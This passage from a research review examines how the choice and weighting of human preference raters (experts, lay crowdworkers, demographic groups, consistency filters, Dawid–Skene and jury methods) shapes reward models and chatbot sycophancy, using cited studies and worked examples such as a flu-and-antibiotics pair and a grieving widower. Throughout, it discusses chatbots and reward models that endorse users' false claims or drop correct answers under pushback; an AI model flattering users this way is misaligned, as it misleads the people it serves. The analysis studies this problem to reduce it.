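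The 60% may make the lay raters look worse than they are. Chi and colleagues counted only instances on which both clinicians agreed, so the clinicians' detection rate was necessarily 100%. The two clinicians agreed only moderately about endorsement, with a kappa of 0.40 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Individual lay raters hardly agreed with one another (0.08 on a related measure). But the average of about three lay ratings agreed with the clinicians' average at 0.41, which suggests that a few lay people together catch some of what each misses alone.

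Endorsement isn't always a fault, because some posters really had been treated badly. Only the lay raters said how helpful they found the replies, so nobody knows whether the clinicians would have chosen the less endorsing ones. None of these studies asked both experts and lay people to choose between a reply that endorses a user's false claim and one that corrects it.

### Where experts fall short

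Experts often disagree, and how a task is set up may matter as much as their credentials. In *LegalScope* (2026), two practising Chinese lawyers independently scored the same answers about real cases. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.68 on whether the citations were relevant, but 0.56 on whether the argument was valid. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025) gave lawyers a detailed list of the issues an answer should cover, and their agreement was 0.87 on a similar measure. These lawyers were also stricter than the AI judges, some of which accepted legal concepts that only resembled the right ones. Neither project included lay raters. They also used different material, so the rubric may not explain the whole gap.

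Experts are laypeople on most subjects. The misconceptions in Sharma and colleagues' study cover physics, nutrition, economics, geology and political conspiracies, and a nurse would have professional knowledge of only a few. Users' questions to chatbots are just as mixed. A developer who pays for experts therefore benefits only by sending each comparison to an expert in its subject, and many messages are about things no profession covers.

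Members of a profession may make the same mistakes, in which case hiring more of them won't help. Shekar and colleagues had three physicians compare doctors' answers with AI answers. These physicians knew which were which, and rated the AI answers lower on accuracy, strength and completeness. Six others, who didn't know, saw no significant difference. The two groups were different people, so the comparison isn't clean, but it suggests that medical training didn't keep the first group from being biased against AI answers. A profession may even benefit from some errors. One misconception in Sharma and colleagues' study is that medical staff treat patients impartially whatever their weight, and doctors might not be the best judges of that.

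Experts may be open to flattery too, particularly if they write their own prompts. Yao and colleagues found that a professor's claim generally swayed pretrained models more than an unreliable stranger's. If chatbots treat users the same way, a nurse who mentions her job would get more agreement than other raters do, including when she is wrong, and would then be rating answers that defer to her authority. None of the studies above tested whether experts enjoy such deference less than other people do.

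### Sources, practice and AI assistance

A developer could instead help ordinary raters check answers. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked online workers, who could search the web, whether sentences written by Gemini were accurate. Individual workers were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority verdict on each sentence was right 80.6% of the time. An AI fact-checker with a search engine reached 87.7%. Using people only for the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was lowest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

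The researchers then showed workers different parts of the AI's research. When the AI's verdict was right, seeing only its search results and selected quotations raised workers' accuracy on the difficult sentences from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the verdict was wrong, workers did no worse than without help. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to about 86% when the AI was right, but made workers significantly less accurate than unaided ones when it was wrong. The combined system reached 91.3% accuracy when workers saw the quotations alone and several people voted on each difficult sentence.

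If the goal is to reduce sycophancy, this is a reason to show raters sources about antibiotics and flu instead of an AI's assessment of the two answers. Fein and colleagues found that reward models often favour answers that agree with a user's mistake, and an AI adviser with the same bias could mislead raters who would otherwise have caught the error.

After the same pool of workers had more practice, their unaided accuracy rose to 82.7%. The quotations no longer helped, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made their ratings worse. Jain and colleagues attribute the improvement to practice, but time may also have contributed. Workers completed about 25 ratings an hour in the first round and an average of 13 an hour across the later experiments, so they seem to have spent nearly twice as long on each. Separating the two effects would require randomly giving some raters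 more time than others, which no study described here did.

Another proposal is to let two AI systems argue in front of the rater. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited people with no expertise in unfamiliar topics such as mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules. By design, about half began with a false belief about the topic. Among those who read a short debate, the share who picked the true statement rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. A single AI adviser, which argued for either the true or the false statement and answered questions, did not improve accuracy, which went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

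A preference comparison already shows the rater two answers, but both address the user, and neither points out what is wrong with the other. A debate would add that criticism. But the participants were still wrong more than 40% of the time, and Jain and colleagues found no benefit from showing workers two opposed AI arguments. Their workers could already search the web and saw one round of argument instead of three, so the results don't necessarily conflict.

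Letting raters confer may be risky. Carro and colleagues, whose judges included both people and language models, also had panels of judges deliberate. On panels that weren't diverse, judges in a correct minority gave up their answer more often than judges in a mistaken minority did, even when the correct minority had been more confident. The pattern reversed on diverse panels. Accuracy improved most, from 45.8% to 65.3%, when several people voted separately and some votes counted for more.

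The easiest way to help raters may be to ask them more specific questions. Hosking and colleagues found that people who first checked an answer for particular errors gave overall scores that tracked those errors more closely. Coyne describes a related practice at DeepMind, which asked raters whether an answer broke specific rules, such as one against giving financial advice. Asking raters "Does this reply contain a false medical claim?" before asking for their preference would at least make them consider it. They would still have to find out whether the claims were true, and Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers missed most errors even when told to look for them.

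### From ratings to trained models

No known study has trained otherwise identical models on expert and lay ratings and compared how sycophantic they became. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) describes even the general link between the quality of preference data and the resulting model's performance as unclear. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) argues that quality does matter, because reward models already outperform non-expert raters in many cases and only the best annotations can improve them further. This argument doesn't address sycophancy specifically, and a reward model can be more accurate than a layperson on most questions but still favour answers that agree with users' mistakes.

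The closest study to the missing experiment used a different task. For *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) had 25 people label techniques of social influence, such as ways of pressuring a teenager, in written dialogues. Ten were psychologists or communication experts, and the rest were teachers, parents and adolescents. Everyone labelled 30 texts, worked through about 174 more, and then labelled the first 30 again. The experts' descriptions changed more than the others'. For example, the experts listed one more consequence per text on average the second time. Agreement about the techniques stayed low, at 0.32 before and 0.33 after.

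The researchers trained language models on the early and the late labels and found that the choice of labels affected performance. But each text's labels combined the votes of two experts and three non-experts, so the models can't be used to compare experts with non-experts. The models also learned to detect influence in other people's conversations, and nobody tested whether the models agreed with users.

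A direct test would vary knowledge and time separately, since specialists' higher fees may pay for both. Nurses and lay people could rate the same medical comparisons, with half of each group limited to three minutes and the other half given no limit. Researchers could then train one model on each of the four sets of ratings and test whether they agree with users' false medical claims. The results would show whether a developer should pay for nurses' knowledge or for more time from any rater.

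## Whether disagreement between raters is error or a difference in values

Raters may disagree about whether a reply should correct the user. Giving experts more weight makes sense if the dissenters have the facts wrong, but a representative pool makes more sense if they know the facts and want chatbots to behave differently. Developers can't tell which is the case from the votes alone, so they need to know the dissenters' reasons.

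### What raters disagree about

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of why raters disagree, based on two datasets. In MultiPref, four people compared each of about 10,000 pairs of answers. In HelpSteer2, an earlier dataset from NVIDIA, three to five people scored both answers in each of about 12,000 pairs. The researchers called a pair contested if raters favoured different answers and at least one had more than a slight preference. That was true of 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

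The researchers then read 100 contested pairs from each dataset, sorted the likely causes into ten categories, and checked the categories on 50 more. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Class | Cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | The request was unclear | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
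| Style | Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Refusing on grounds of safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Refusing because the model can't do the task | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One answer complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Mistakes | Errors, inventions or garbled text | 14% | 24% |

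Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual taste rather than raters' errors. If so, more knowledgeable raters would settle only a minority of contested pairs. But the researchers inferred the causes by reading the answers and didn't ask the raters for their reasons. If a rater missed a false claim and chose the longer answer, the researchers could easily attribute the disagreement to length. The shares attributed to mistakes may therefore be too low.

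None of the ten categories covers agreeing with the user, though disagreements about this may fall under some of them. The example for the category "two different ways of refusing" is a question that assumes Latinos are privileged. One reply says that Latinos, like everyone, can be privileged or oppressed, while the other tells the user that the assumption is wrong. Raters who preferred different replies were at least partly disagreeing about whether to challenge the user.

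Researchers could use MultiPref to learn more about how knowledge affects disagreement. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), two of the four raters for each pair of answers had a graduate degree in the relevant field and the other two were ordinary crowdworkers. If ignorance caused a disagreement, the two experts should usually agree and differ from the crowdworkers, whereas a difference in taste should divide the experts too. The raters judged truthfulness separately from helpfulness, so researchers could check whether people who disagreed about which answer was better also disagreed about which was true. The published shares don't separate disagreements caused by ignorance from those caused by taste.

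A reward model's scores can hide how much raters disagreed about a pair of answers. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model to predict HelpSteer2's five-point scores from the raters' combined labels. It scored one answer 1.57 points above the other where raters agreed, and 1.34 points above where some raters clearly preferred one answer and others clearly preferred the other. A chatbot trained on those scores would learn to give the answer one side preferred almost as strongly as if the raters had agreed.

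### What demographic groups predict

Researchers often look for differences in values by comparing demographic groups. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023) presents POPQUORN, a dataset of 45,000 judgements from 1,484 people who matched the US population on sex, age and race. In one task, 262 of them rated how offensive Reddit comments were on a scale of 1 to 5. Black participants rated the same comments about 0.29 points higher than white participants did, and people aged 60 to 64 rated them 0.31 points higher than the youngest adults. Ratings didn't differ significantly between men and women or by level of education.

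Education did matter in a task with right answers. When 459 people answered reading-comprehension questions, those with graduate degrees scored about 6 points higher on a 100-point scale than those who had only finished high school. This is consistent with education affecting skill but not taste. Race and age also predicted the scores, though, so a difference between groups doesn't prove a difference in values. Pei and Jurgens note that the gaps mirror known inequalities in education and economic opportunity.

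A mismatch with an answer key doesn't prove that the rater made an error. In a sample of 50 answers that didn't fully match the key, Pei and Jurgens found eight where the participants were right and the key was wrong.

*DICES Dataset* (2023) applies the same approach to the safety of chatbot conversations, with many ratings of each conversation and details about the raters. Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, found that raters' demographics predicted the safety ratings in DICES only weakly, but were more strongly linked to ratings of toxicity, politeness and offensiveness.

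Even when two groups reliably differ in their average ratings, knowing someone's group is a poor way to predict their rating. With POPQUORN's gap of 0.29 points, and assuming a standard deviation of 1 point within each group, a random member of the group with the higher average would give a higher rating than a random member of the other group only 58% of the time. The ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member.

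Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested how much knowing a person's demographic group improves predictions already based on that person's own ratings. They trained a model with a separate component for each of 5,002 people to predict whether that person would call a comment toxic. They then added components shared by people of the same gender, age, education or sexual orientation. As a control, they shuffled people among the groups at random. For women, the model's accuracy score was 62.2 out of 100 with no groups, 62.3 with the real groups and 62.4 with the random ones. The differences were not statistically significant for any group.

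That model already had other ratings by the same people, so demographics might still help predict ratings by new people. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tested this on five datasets with 2,614 raters. When the model had other ratings by a person, a description of their age, gender, race and education improved its predictions, but an identification number improved them much more. For new raters, the description barely improved on predictions from the text alone. The earlier improvement came mainly from people with an unusual combination of traits, because the description could identify them individually.

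Xu and colleagues offer some evidence on the other side. Their model processes each judgement with components it selects partly by the rater's demographics, and it predicted toxicity ratings better than rival models for every group they examined. But 40% of the raters in the toxicity test set were also in the training set, as were at least 85% in the other datasets. The model also used each rater's identity, so its success doesn't show that demographics alone would predict a new rater's judgements.

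Developers can change the average rating by recruiting a different mix of raters, but they can't tell from a rater's age or political party whether she disagreed with the others because she lacked knowledge or because she holds different values.

### Two readings of "helpful"

Raters may also disagree because they interpret the same question differently. For example, one may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean supportive. Ghafouri and colleagues call this "measurement non-invariance", a term from psychological testing for an item that measures different things in different people.

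A man whose wife died of cancer a month after an operation might tell a chatbot that the cancer spread because the surgeon let air reach the tumour, and that he can't forgive himself for agreeing to the surgery. One reply could offer condolences and assure him that anyone would feel as he does, but not correct his false claim about the air. Another could offer briefer condolences and explain that air could not have spread the cancer.

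The raters are told to pick the more helpful reply. Suppose half of them take "helpful" to mean informative and choose the correction 90% of the time, while the other half take it to mean supportive and choose the correction 20% of the time. The correction then wins 55% of the votes, and the pool seems almost evenly divided over whether to correct a grieving man, even though all the raters might agree on which reply is more accurate and which is more soothing.

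Other raters could choose the consoling reply for different reasons. One may believe that air spreads cancer. Another may know that it doesn't, understand that the developer cares about accuracy, and still think that a chatbot should not correct a widower's explanation yet. Only the second has a different view of how a chatbot should behave. If she is right, the reply isn't sycophantic under Li and colleagues' definition, which requires that a correction was due.

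Some evidence suggests that how raters interpret the criterion matters. In two studies for *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026), 291 and 295 people each read one conversation and rated the chatbot in it. The more uncritical agreement they saw, the more empathetic they found the chatbot (a correlation of 0.34 in both studies), but agreement had practically no relation to trust (−0.01 and 0.02). A rater who equates helpfulness with empathy might therefore reward agreement, while one who equates it with trustworthiness would not tend to. These are correlations between people's impressions of one chatbot each, and nobody chose between two replies.

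Researchers who measure sycophancy face the same difficulty. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) describes two tests that ranked the same models in opposite orders. Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic on SycEval, which mostly measures agreement with users' factual claims, and the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, which measures social sycophancy.

Coyne's remedy of splitting the task applies here too. Kirk and colleagues report that PRISM's participants, for example, scored separately whether a model "was helpful and relevant to my request", whether it was safe, and whether it summarised several viewpoints. That wording narrows the question, but raters could still disagree about whether the widower was asking for an explanation or for comfort. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing raters about how they understood the criterion, and testing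 statistically whether an item works the same way across groups. They point out that the remedy depends on the cause of the disagreement, since real differences in values may justify personalised models, whereas different readings of a word call for a better question.

### Training models on different groups

In a few experiments, researchers have trained the same models on different people's judgements. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five replies to prompts about gender for five qualities, including toxicity, helpfulness and emotional awareness. The researchers then trained seven models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups and had GPT-4o-mini score the results.

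Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on white participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants'. The researchers describe these differences as roughly 3 to 5 percentage points. They did not train separate models on American and German ratings, and they did not measure whether any model agreed with users' false claims.

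The results for emotional awareness are hard to interpret. Conservative and Black participants rated the replies higher for emotional awareness than liberal and white participants did, yet the models trained on their ratings scored lower. Perhaps generous ratings gave the models less guidance on what to improve. Or perhaps GPT-4o-mini, which scored the models, applied a definition of emotional awareness closer to that of the liberal and white participants, in which case the scores partly measure how well each group's definition matches the one it applied. GPT-4o-mini agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but the experts may have used the same definition. Participants within each group also disagreed about toxicity, with agreement between 0.33 and 0.44, where 1 is perfect.

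In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) tested whether a representative panel trains a better model than a larger, unrepresentative pool. They drew 145 of PRISM's raters by lottery, with quotas for seven traits so that the panel resembled the US population. They then trained one Llama model on the panel's choices and another on the choices of all 1,394 raters, and used GPT-5.2 to compare the models' answers against 75 principles that about 1,000 Americans had helped to write. The panel's model won 61.8% of the time.

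Representativeness may not be the whole explanation. Only 56 of the 145 panellists were recorded as being in the United States. Every panellist also had equal influence on training, whereas in the full pool people who supplied more comparisons had more influence. The main comparison didn't include a random panel of the same size, which would have helped to separate these effects. Sana and colleagues didn't measure sycophancy.

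Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, did measure it, but trained on opinions instead of ratings. They took the most common answers that 13 American demographic groups had given to survey questions, had a language model turn them into arguments, and trained four small models to prefer each group's answers. They tested the results on Reddit posts whose writers other readers had judged to be in the wrong, and on factual questions where the user objected to the model's first answer. The scores in the table are averages across the four models. The validation scores are comparable only within each pair of rows, because the posts differed from pair to pair.

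| Opinions used in training | Validation of the poster (1 to 5) | Questions on which the model dropped a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 2.93 | 10.1% |
| Republicans | 2.66 | 13.1% |
| High school or less | 2.72 | 13.2% |
| College degree or more | 2.84 | 10.7% |

The models trained on Democrats' opinions validated posters more but gave up correct answers less often, and the contrast by education shows the same pattern. A developer choosing between these groups to reduce sycophancy would therefore make a different choice depending on the measure used. The exact sizes of these differences are uncertain because the researchers trained each version only once, and more than half of the gap in how often models gave up correct answers comes from one model, Llama.

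Zhao and colleagues doubt that the validation scores measure deference alone. One poster had left work for five hours when his grandmother was in hospital, and later clashed with his supervisor over a long lunch break. The model trained on Democrats' opinions sided with him and suggested that the employer had a staffing problem, while the one trained on Republicans' opinions defended workplace rules. The most similar item in the training data was a survey question about cutting working hours for one's family, which the two groups had answered in opposite ways. The first model may have learned a view about work and family that happened to favour this poster. Researchers testing for sycophancy can therefore mistake a difference in values for flattery.

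### Telling the cases apart

A developer could investigate a split vote by changing one thing at a time. For the widower's message, the steps might look like this:

| Step | What a change of choice suggests | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Show the same pair again much later, without warning | The rater wasn't attending or had no settled preference | More ratings of each pair, or an easier task |
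| Supply the facts about air and cancer | The rater believed the claim or wasn't sure | Sources, or raters who know the subject |
| Ask which reply is more accurate, which is more comforting, and which the chatbot should send | The rater had read "helpful" in another way | Clearer instructions |
| No change after all three | The rater may have a different view of how to treat the bereaved | Raters who represent the people affected |

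The third step is easy to get wrong. If the new instructions told raters to put accuracy first, nearly everyone would choose the correction, including those who think it is the wrong thing to send. The data would no longer show the disagreement, even though the raters' values hadn't changed. Asking about accuracy and comfort separately avoids this, because the last question still lets raters decide how to weigh the two.

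Some raters would change their minds without any help, so the developer also needs to show one group the same pair twice without new information. Suppose 45% of this group choose the consoling reply the first time, and 10% switch the second time, half in each direction. Someone who clicks at random switches half the time, so if random clicking explains all the switching, 20% of the raters are clicking at random. Half of them choose the consoling reply, which accounts for 10 of the 45 percentage points. In a second group, which reads the facts first, 33% choose the consoling reply. In a third, which reads the facts and gets the separate questions, 20% say the chatbot should send it. Subtracting the 10 points for random clicks leaves about 10% of raters who knew the facts, understood the question and still preferred to leave the claim uncorrected.

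That remainder may include disagreement about facts the factsheet didn't cover. One rater may expect the correction to relieve the widower's guilt, and another expect him to stop listening. A grief counsellor might know which is more likely, so expertise could still matter after everyone has accepted that air doesn't spread cancer. The raters might also agree on the likely effects and still differ on how much a few weeks of comfort are worth.

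The procedure starts from a split vote, so it would miss errors that all the raters share. If every rater believed that air spreads cancer, the vote might not split, and the developer would have no reason to hand out the factsheet.

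## How raters can be weighted and what weighting can repair

A developer who trusts some raters more than others can give their choices more weight instead of hiring a new pool. A weight of 2 doubles a choice's influence on the reward model's scores, and a weight of 0 discards the choice. In the earlier mixed pool with 35% careful and 50% deferential raters, giving the careful raters a weight of 1.5 would be enough to make the reward model score correction above agreement, but the developer would first have to identify those raters.

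Anyone weighting raters also has to decide what the weights are for. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) argues that choosing what to estimate comes before fitting a richer model. The weights that best recover a fact about influenza differ from those that best describe what the public wants from a chatbot.

### Weights for accuracy

Suppose one of the two flu answers is right, nobody knows in advance which, and raters make their errors independently. If a rater is right with probability $p$, her vote multiplies the odds in favour of her choice by $p/(1-p)$. Several votes multiply the odds together, so their logarithms add up. Each rater should therefore get the weight

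$$w = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

and the answer with the larger total wins. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) credits this rule to Nitzan and Paroush, who showed in 1982 that no other rule makes fewer errors if the raters' accuracies are known.

A nurse who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and a lay rater who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41. The nurse outweighs five lay raters who all disagree with her (2.03 together) but not six (2.43). With five against her, the chance that she is right is only 54%.

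With one nurse and five lay raters, the rule always follows the nurse, so it is right 90% of the time. A majority vote of the five lay raters would be right 68% of the time. Giving all six people one vote each, with a coin toss for ties, would raise that to 77%, less than half of the improvement from following the nurse. A majority vote would need about 40 lay raters to match her accuracy. At $15 an hour each, they would cost about four times as much as the nurse at $150 an hour.

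All of this, like Condorcet's argument, depends on raters making independent errors. Six lay raters who err independently are all wrong on 0.4% of comparisons, but six who share a misconception about antibiotics will all be wrong on most comparisons that involve it. *A Law of Large Numbers for Weighted Majority* describes an extreme case in which voters' information is so closely linked that the majority is right no more often than a single voter, however many people vote.

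A single accuracy figure doesn't show how a rater's accuracy varies by subject. Someone who is right 60% of the time overall might be right 90% of the time about cooking and 20% of the time about antibiotics. The rule would give her a negative weight on antibiotics, so her vote would count against the answer she picks. The developer could use such weights only by testing raters separately on each subject.

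Tests are also noisy. A rater who is right 75% of the time should have a weight of 1.10, but she could easily score anywhere from 55% to 95% on a 20-question test, which would give her a weight between 0.20 and 2.94. A perfect score would make her weight infinite. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* concludes that when the accuracies are only estimates, the standard frequentist approach offers no single best rule.

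For sycophancy, the content of the test matters as much as its length. A nurse who likes to agree with people can get full marks on a quiz about antibiotics and still choose the response that endorses a user's mistake. The test therefore has to include comparisons like the flu pair, in which the user is wrong. It also needs some in which the user is right, or raters who always choose the response that contradicts the user will look like experts.

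### Reliability without an answer key

Writing test comparisons with known answers is expensive, so a developer may prefer to judge raters by one another. *Towards Group Learning* (2022) gives a formula for how this can go wrong. A judge who is right with probability $p_j$ agrees with an expert who is right with probability $p_e$ on a share

$$p_j\,p_e + (1-p_j)(1-p_e)$$

of yes-or-no questions. A judge who is right 60% of the time agrees with the nurse 58% of the time. If he takes that as her accuracy, he will give her a weight of 0.32 instead of 2.20. If he is right only 40% of the time, he will give her a negative weight.

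In 1979, the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a more systematic method, which estimates the right answers and each rater's reliability together. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to preference comparisons. Each comparison has an unknown true verdict: the first answer is better, the second is better, or they tie. Each rater has a confusion matrix, a table that shows how often she gives each possible judgment when each verdict is true. The method alternates between two calculations.

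It starts with some guess at the tables and uses them to work out how probable each verdict is:

$$\gamma_{it} = \frac{\pi_t \prod_j C^{(j)}_{t,\,y_{ij}}}{\sum_{t'} \pi_{t'} \prod_j C^{(j)}_{t',\,y_{ij}}}$$

Here $\gamma_{it}$ is the probability that verdict $t$ is true of comparison $i$, $\pi_t$ is how common that verdict is overall, and $C^{(j)}_{t,\,y_{ij}}$ is the chance that rater $j$ would respond as she did if $t$ were true. It then treats these probabilities as the answer key and recalculates every rater's table:

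$$C^{(j)}_{tk} = \frac{\sum_i \gamma_{it}\,\mathbf{1}[y_{ij}=k]}{\sum_i \gamma_{it}}$$

This is the share of comparisons with true verdict $t$ on which rater $j$ gave response $k$. The new tables produce new verdicts, and the cycle repeats until the numbers stabilize.

In this simplified example, most raters share a misconception. Four lay raters and a nurse judge many pairs like the flu pair. Each lay rater picks the endorsement 80% of the time, and the nurse picks the correction 90% of the time. There are no ties, each rater has one accuracy figure, and the first answer key is the majority vote.

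| | Pairs where the key favours the endorsement | Estimated accuracy of each lay rater | Estimated accuracy of the nurse |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the majority vote | 83% | 81% | 26% |
| After one reweighting | 96% | 81% | 11% |

The nurse's score of 26% gives her a weight of −1.05, so her vote for the correction counts as evidence for the endorsement and decides the pairs on which the lay raters split evenly. More rounds only raise the probability that the method assigns to the wrong key. If such pairs were a small part of her work and the lay raters were reliable on the rest, she would keep a good score overall, but the lay raters would still outvote her on the pairs about antibiotics.

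More data can't solve this. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, use a version of the Bradley–Terry model in which each rater $s$ has a competence $\beta_s$ between −1 and 1:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B \mid s) = \sigma\big(\beta_s\,(r_A - r_B)\big)$$

A competence of 1 means a rater is careful, 0 means they click at random, and −1 means they systematically prefer the worse answer. If every score and every competence changes sign, the two minus signs cancel and the predictions stay the same. The model therefore fits the data equally well whether most raters are careful and a few prefer the worse answer, or most are misinformed and a few are experts. To choose between these explanations, the developer needs some comparisons where the better answer is already known, or has to assume that most raters are usually right.

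When most raters are right, the method works, though the gains on real data can be small. Shejole and colleagues tested their method on 250,249 judgements of which of two faces was older. It ordered 79.21% of pairs correctly, compared with 79.01% for an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. On a smaller set about the difficulty of reading passages, accuracy rose from 68.0% to 69.6%. The benefit was much larger after they added artificial spammers who clicked at random, always chose the same side or gave reversed answers. Even when spammers made up 44% of the pool, the methods that estimate competence stayed far more accurate than the ordinary model.

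Huang and colleagues tested their version on language models, using MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They trained a Llama model directly on the MultiPref comparisons, without a separate reward model. Its win rate against a GPT-4 model rose from 35.6% to 38.3% on one benchmark and from 43.7% to 46.6% on another when they used estimated verdicts and gave more influence to pairs on which reliable raters agreed. With a Qwen model, the win rate on the second benchmark fell slightly. Neither benchmark measures sycophancy.

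The estimated verdicts also included more ties, 29% of MultiPref pairs instead of 12%, and the researchers left tied pairs out of training. That may remove noise, but it could also remove pairs on which raters disagree about whether to correct someone. The weighting formula reduces the influence of the remaining contested pairs, but even an evenly split pair gets at least half the weight of a unanimous one.

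The reliability scores need careful interpretation. Huang and colleagues traced the lowest scores in MultiPref mainly to people who had rated very few pairs. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its raters, so the researchers treated everyone who supplied the first rating of a pair as one person, everyone who supplied the second as another, and so on. In MultiPref, a developer could check whether the specialists' scores are higher than the crowdworkers', as they should be if the method detects knowledge.

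A standard remedy for sparse data is to pull each rater's estimate towards the average, and to pull harder the fewer ratings she has given. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) does this to correct for differences in how raters use a scoring scale. For each of 1,394 people in PRISM, it fits a line that converts the reward model's score into an estimate of the score that person would give. On held-out ratings, this cut the prediction error by 8.6% compared with a single line for everybody. But a rising line never changes which of two answers scores higher, so the correction adjusts for generous and stingy scorers but leaves a preference for agreement unchanged.

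Shejole and colleagues describe an earlier model that comes closer to addressing deference. It gives each rater a bias towards one group of items, and a developer could define the groups as answers that agree with the user and answers that correct the user. The model would then identify raters who favour agreement more than others do. If all raters favoured it equally, the model would attribute that preference to the answers themselves and score the agreeing ones higher.

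All these methods also assume that each rater judges consistently over time. If her judgements shift with her working conditions, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect, a single weight would average across her good and bad days.

### Weights that match a population

Pollsters often correct an unrepresentative sample by post-stratification. Each member of group $g$ gets the weight

$$w_g = \frac{\text{group's share of the population}}{\text{group's share of the sample}}$$

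If people over 60 make up 10% of the raters but 36% of the population, each older rater gets a weight of about 3.6 and each younger one about 0.7, so an older rater counts about five times as much as a younger one.

This makes the result less precise, because it depends heavily on a few people. Survey statisticians measure the loss with the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

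If ten older raters have weight 5 and the other ninety have weight 1, the effective sample size is $140^2/340$, or about 58, so the 100 raters give only the precision of about 58 equally weighted ones. Weighting also assumes that the ten older people who signed up for rating work choose as other older people would.

Demographic weights correct the mix of groups but not a habit that the groups share. Suppose 30% of younger and 50% of older people would pick the endorsement on its merits, and siding with the user adds 10 points to both figures. The true figure for the population is 37%, but the unweighted raters give 42%, and weighting raises that to 47%. The estimate gets worse because the shortage of older raters had offset half of the inflation.

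If one group of raters preferred answers that side with the user more than another group did, weighting would bring the pool's deference to the population's level, which could be higher or lower. There is little evidence that familiar traits would identify such groups. Cheng and colleagues found no trait that significantly changed how much people liked validation. Raj tested whether six traits, including age, education and politics, predicted how people in PRISM used the scoring scale. Only gender had a significant effect after correction for multiple tests, and it explained 1.8% of the variation in people's overall score levels. These studies measured liking for validation and use of a scale, so groups could still differ in what they think a chatbot should do, and post-stratification is useful where they do.

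### Filtering for consistency

A developer can show raters some pairs twice and drop the people who contradict themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend excluding or downweighting responses that show no stable preference, and treating partly stable ones as weaker evidence.

Filtering out raters who contradict themselves on repeated pairs catches random clicking, but it can't separate good judgement from deference. A rater who picks the same option with probability $p$ each time will contradict herself on a share $2p(1-p)$ of repeated pairs. A careful rater who picks the response that corrects the user 80% of the time will contradict herself on 32% of pairs. A deferential rater who picks the response that endorses the user 80% of the time will have the same rate, so the filter would keep or drop both.

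Because random clicks weaken a pool's leaning, removing them from a pool that favours agreement also makes the reward model favour it more strongly.

A filter may also remove people whose views differ from those of the people it keeps. In PluriHarms, the removed raters were more permissive, and removing them changed 18.6% of the majority verdicts. Some of them may have been careless, but others may have seen both sides of a question and answered it differently at different times. Suppose 40 of 100 raters always want the widower corrected about his wife's cancer, 30 never do, and 30 are torn and choose consolation two times in three. In the full pool, 50% of choices favour correction. Without the torn raters, the figure is 57%, and the developer might mistake a change in who is counted for an improvement in data quality.

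### Keeping groups apart

The methods so far combine everyone into one set of scores. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) instead trains a model to predict how toxic each rater in a dataset would rate a comment. The developer then specifies a jury, for example six women and six men split evenly between four ethnic groups. The system repeatedly draws juries of raters who fit that description, averages their predicted ratings within each jury, and reports the median across juries.

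Eighteen moderators of online communities designed juries for this task. Their juries contained 2.9 times as many non-White members as the dataset would have supplied by default, and the change in membership altered 14% of the classifications. The model's error in predicting an individual juror's rating was 0.62 points, compared with 1.05 for a standard model trained on averaged labels.

A jury's membership can vary by topic, so a developer could reserve seats for nurses when a message is about medicine and for bereaved people when it is about grief. The system can also calculate the smallest change in membership that would reverse a verdict. For the flu pair, this would show how many nurses are needed to outvote everyone else. But the verdicts are predictions of how people who never saw the comment would judge it. The developer also still chooses the jury, and jury learning makes that choice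 explicit but doesn't determine which choice is right.

Another approach is to protect whichever group the model serves worst. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, first sort raters into groups without using demographics. They assign each rater to whichever of several reward models best predicts her choices, retrain each model on the raters assigned to it, and repeat. They then train the chatbot on

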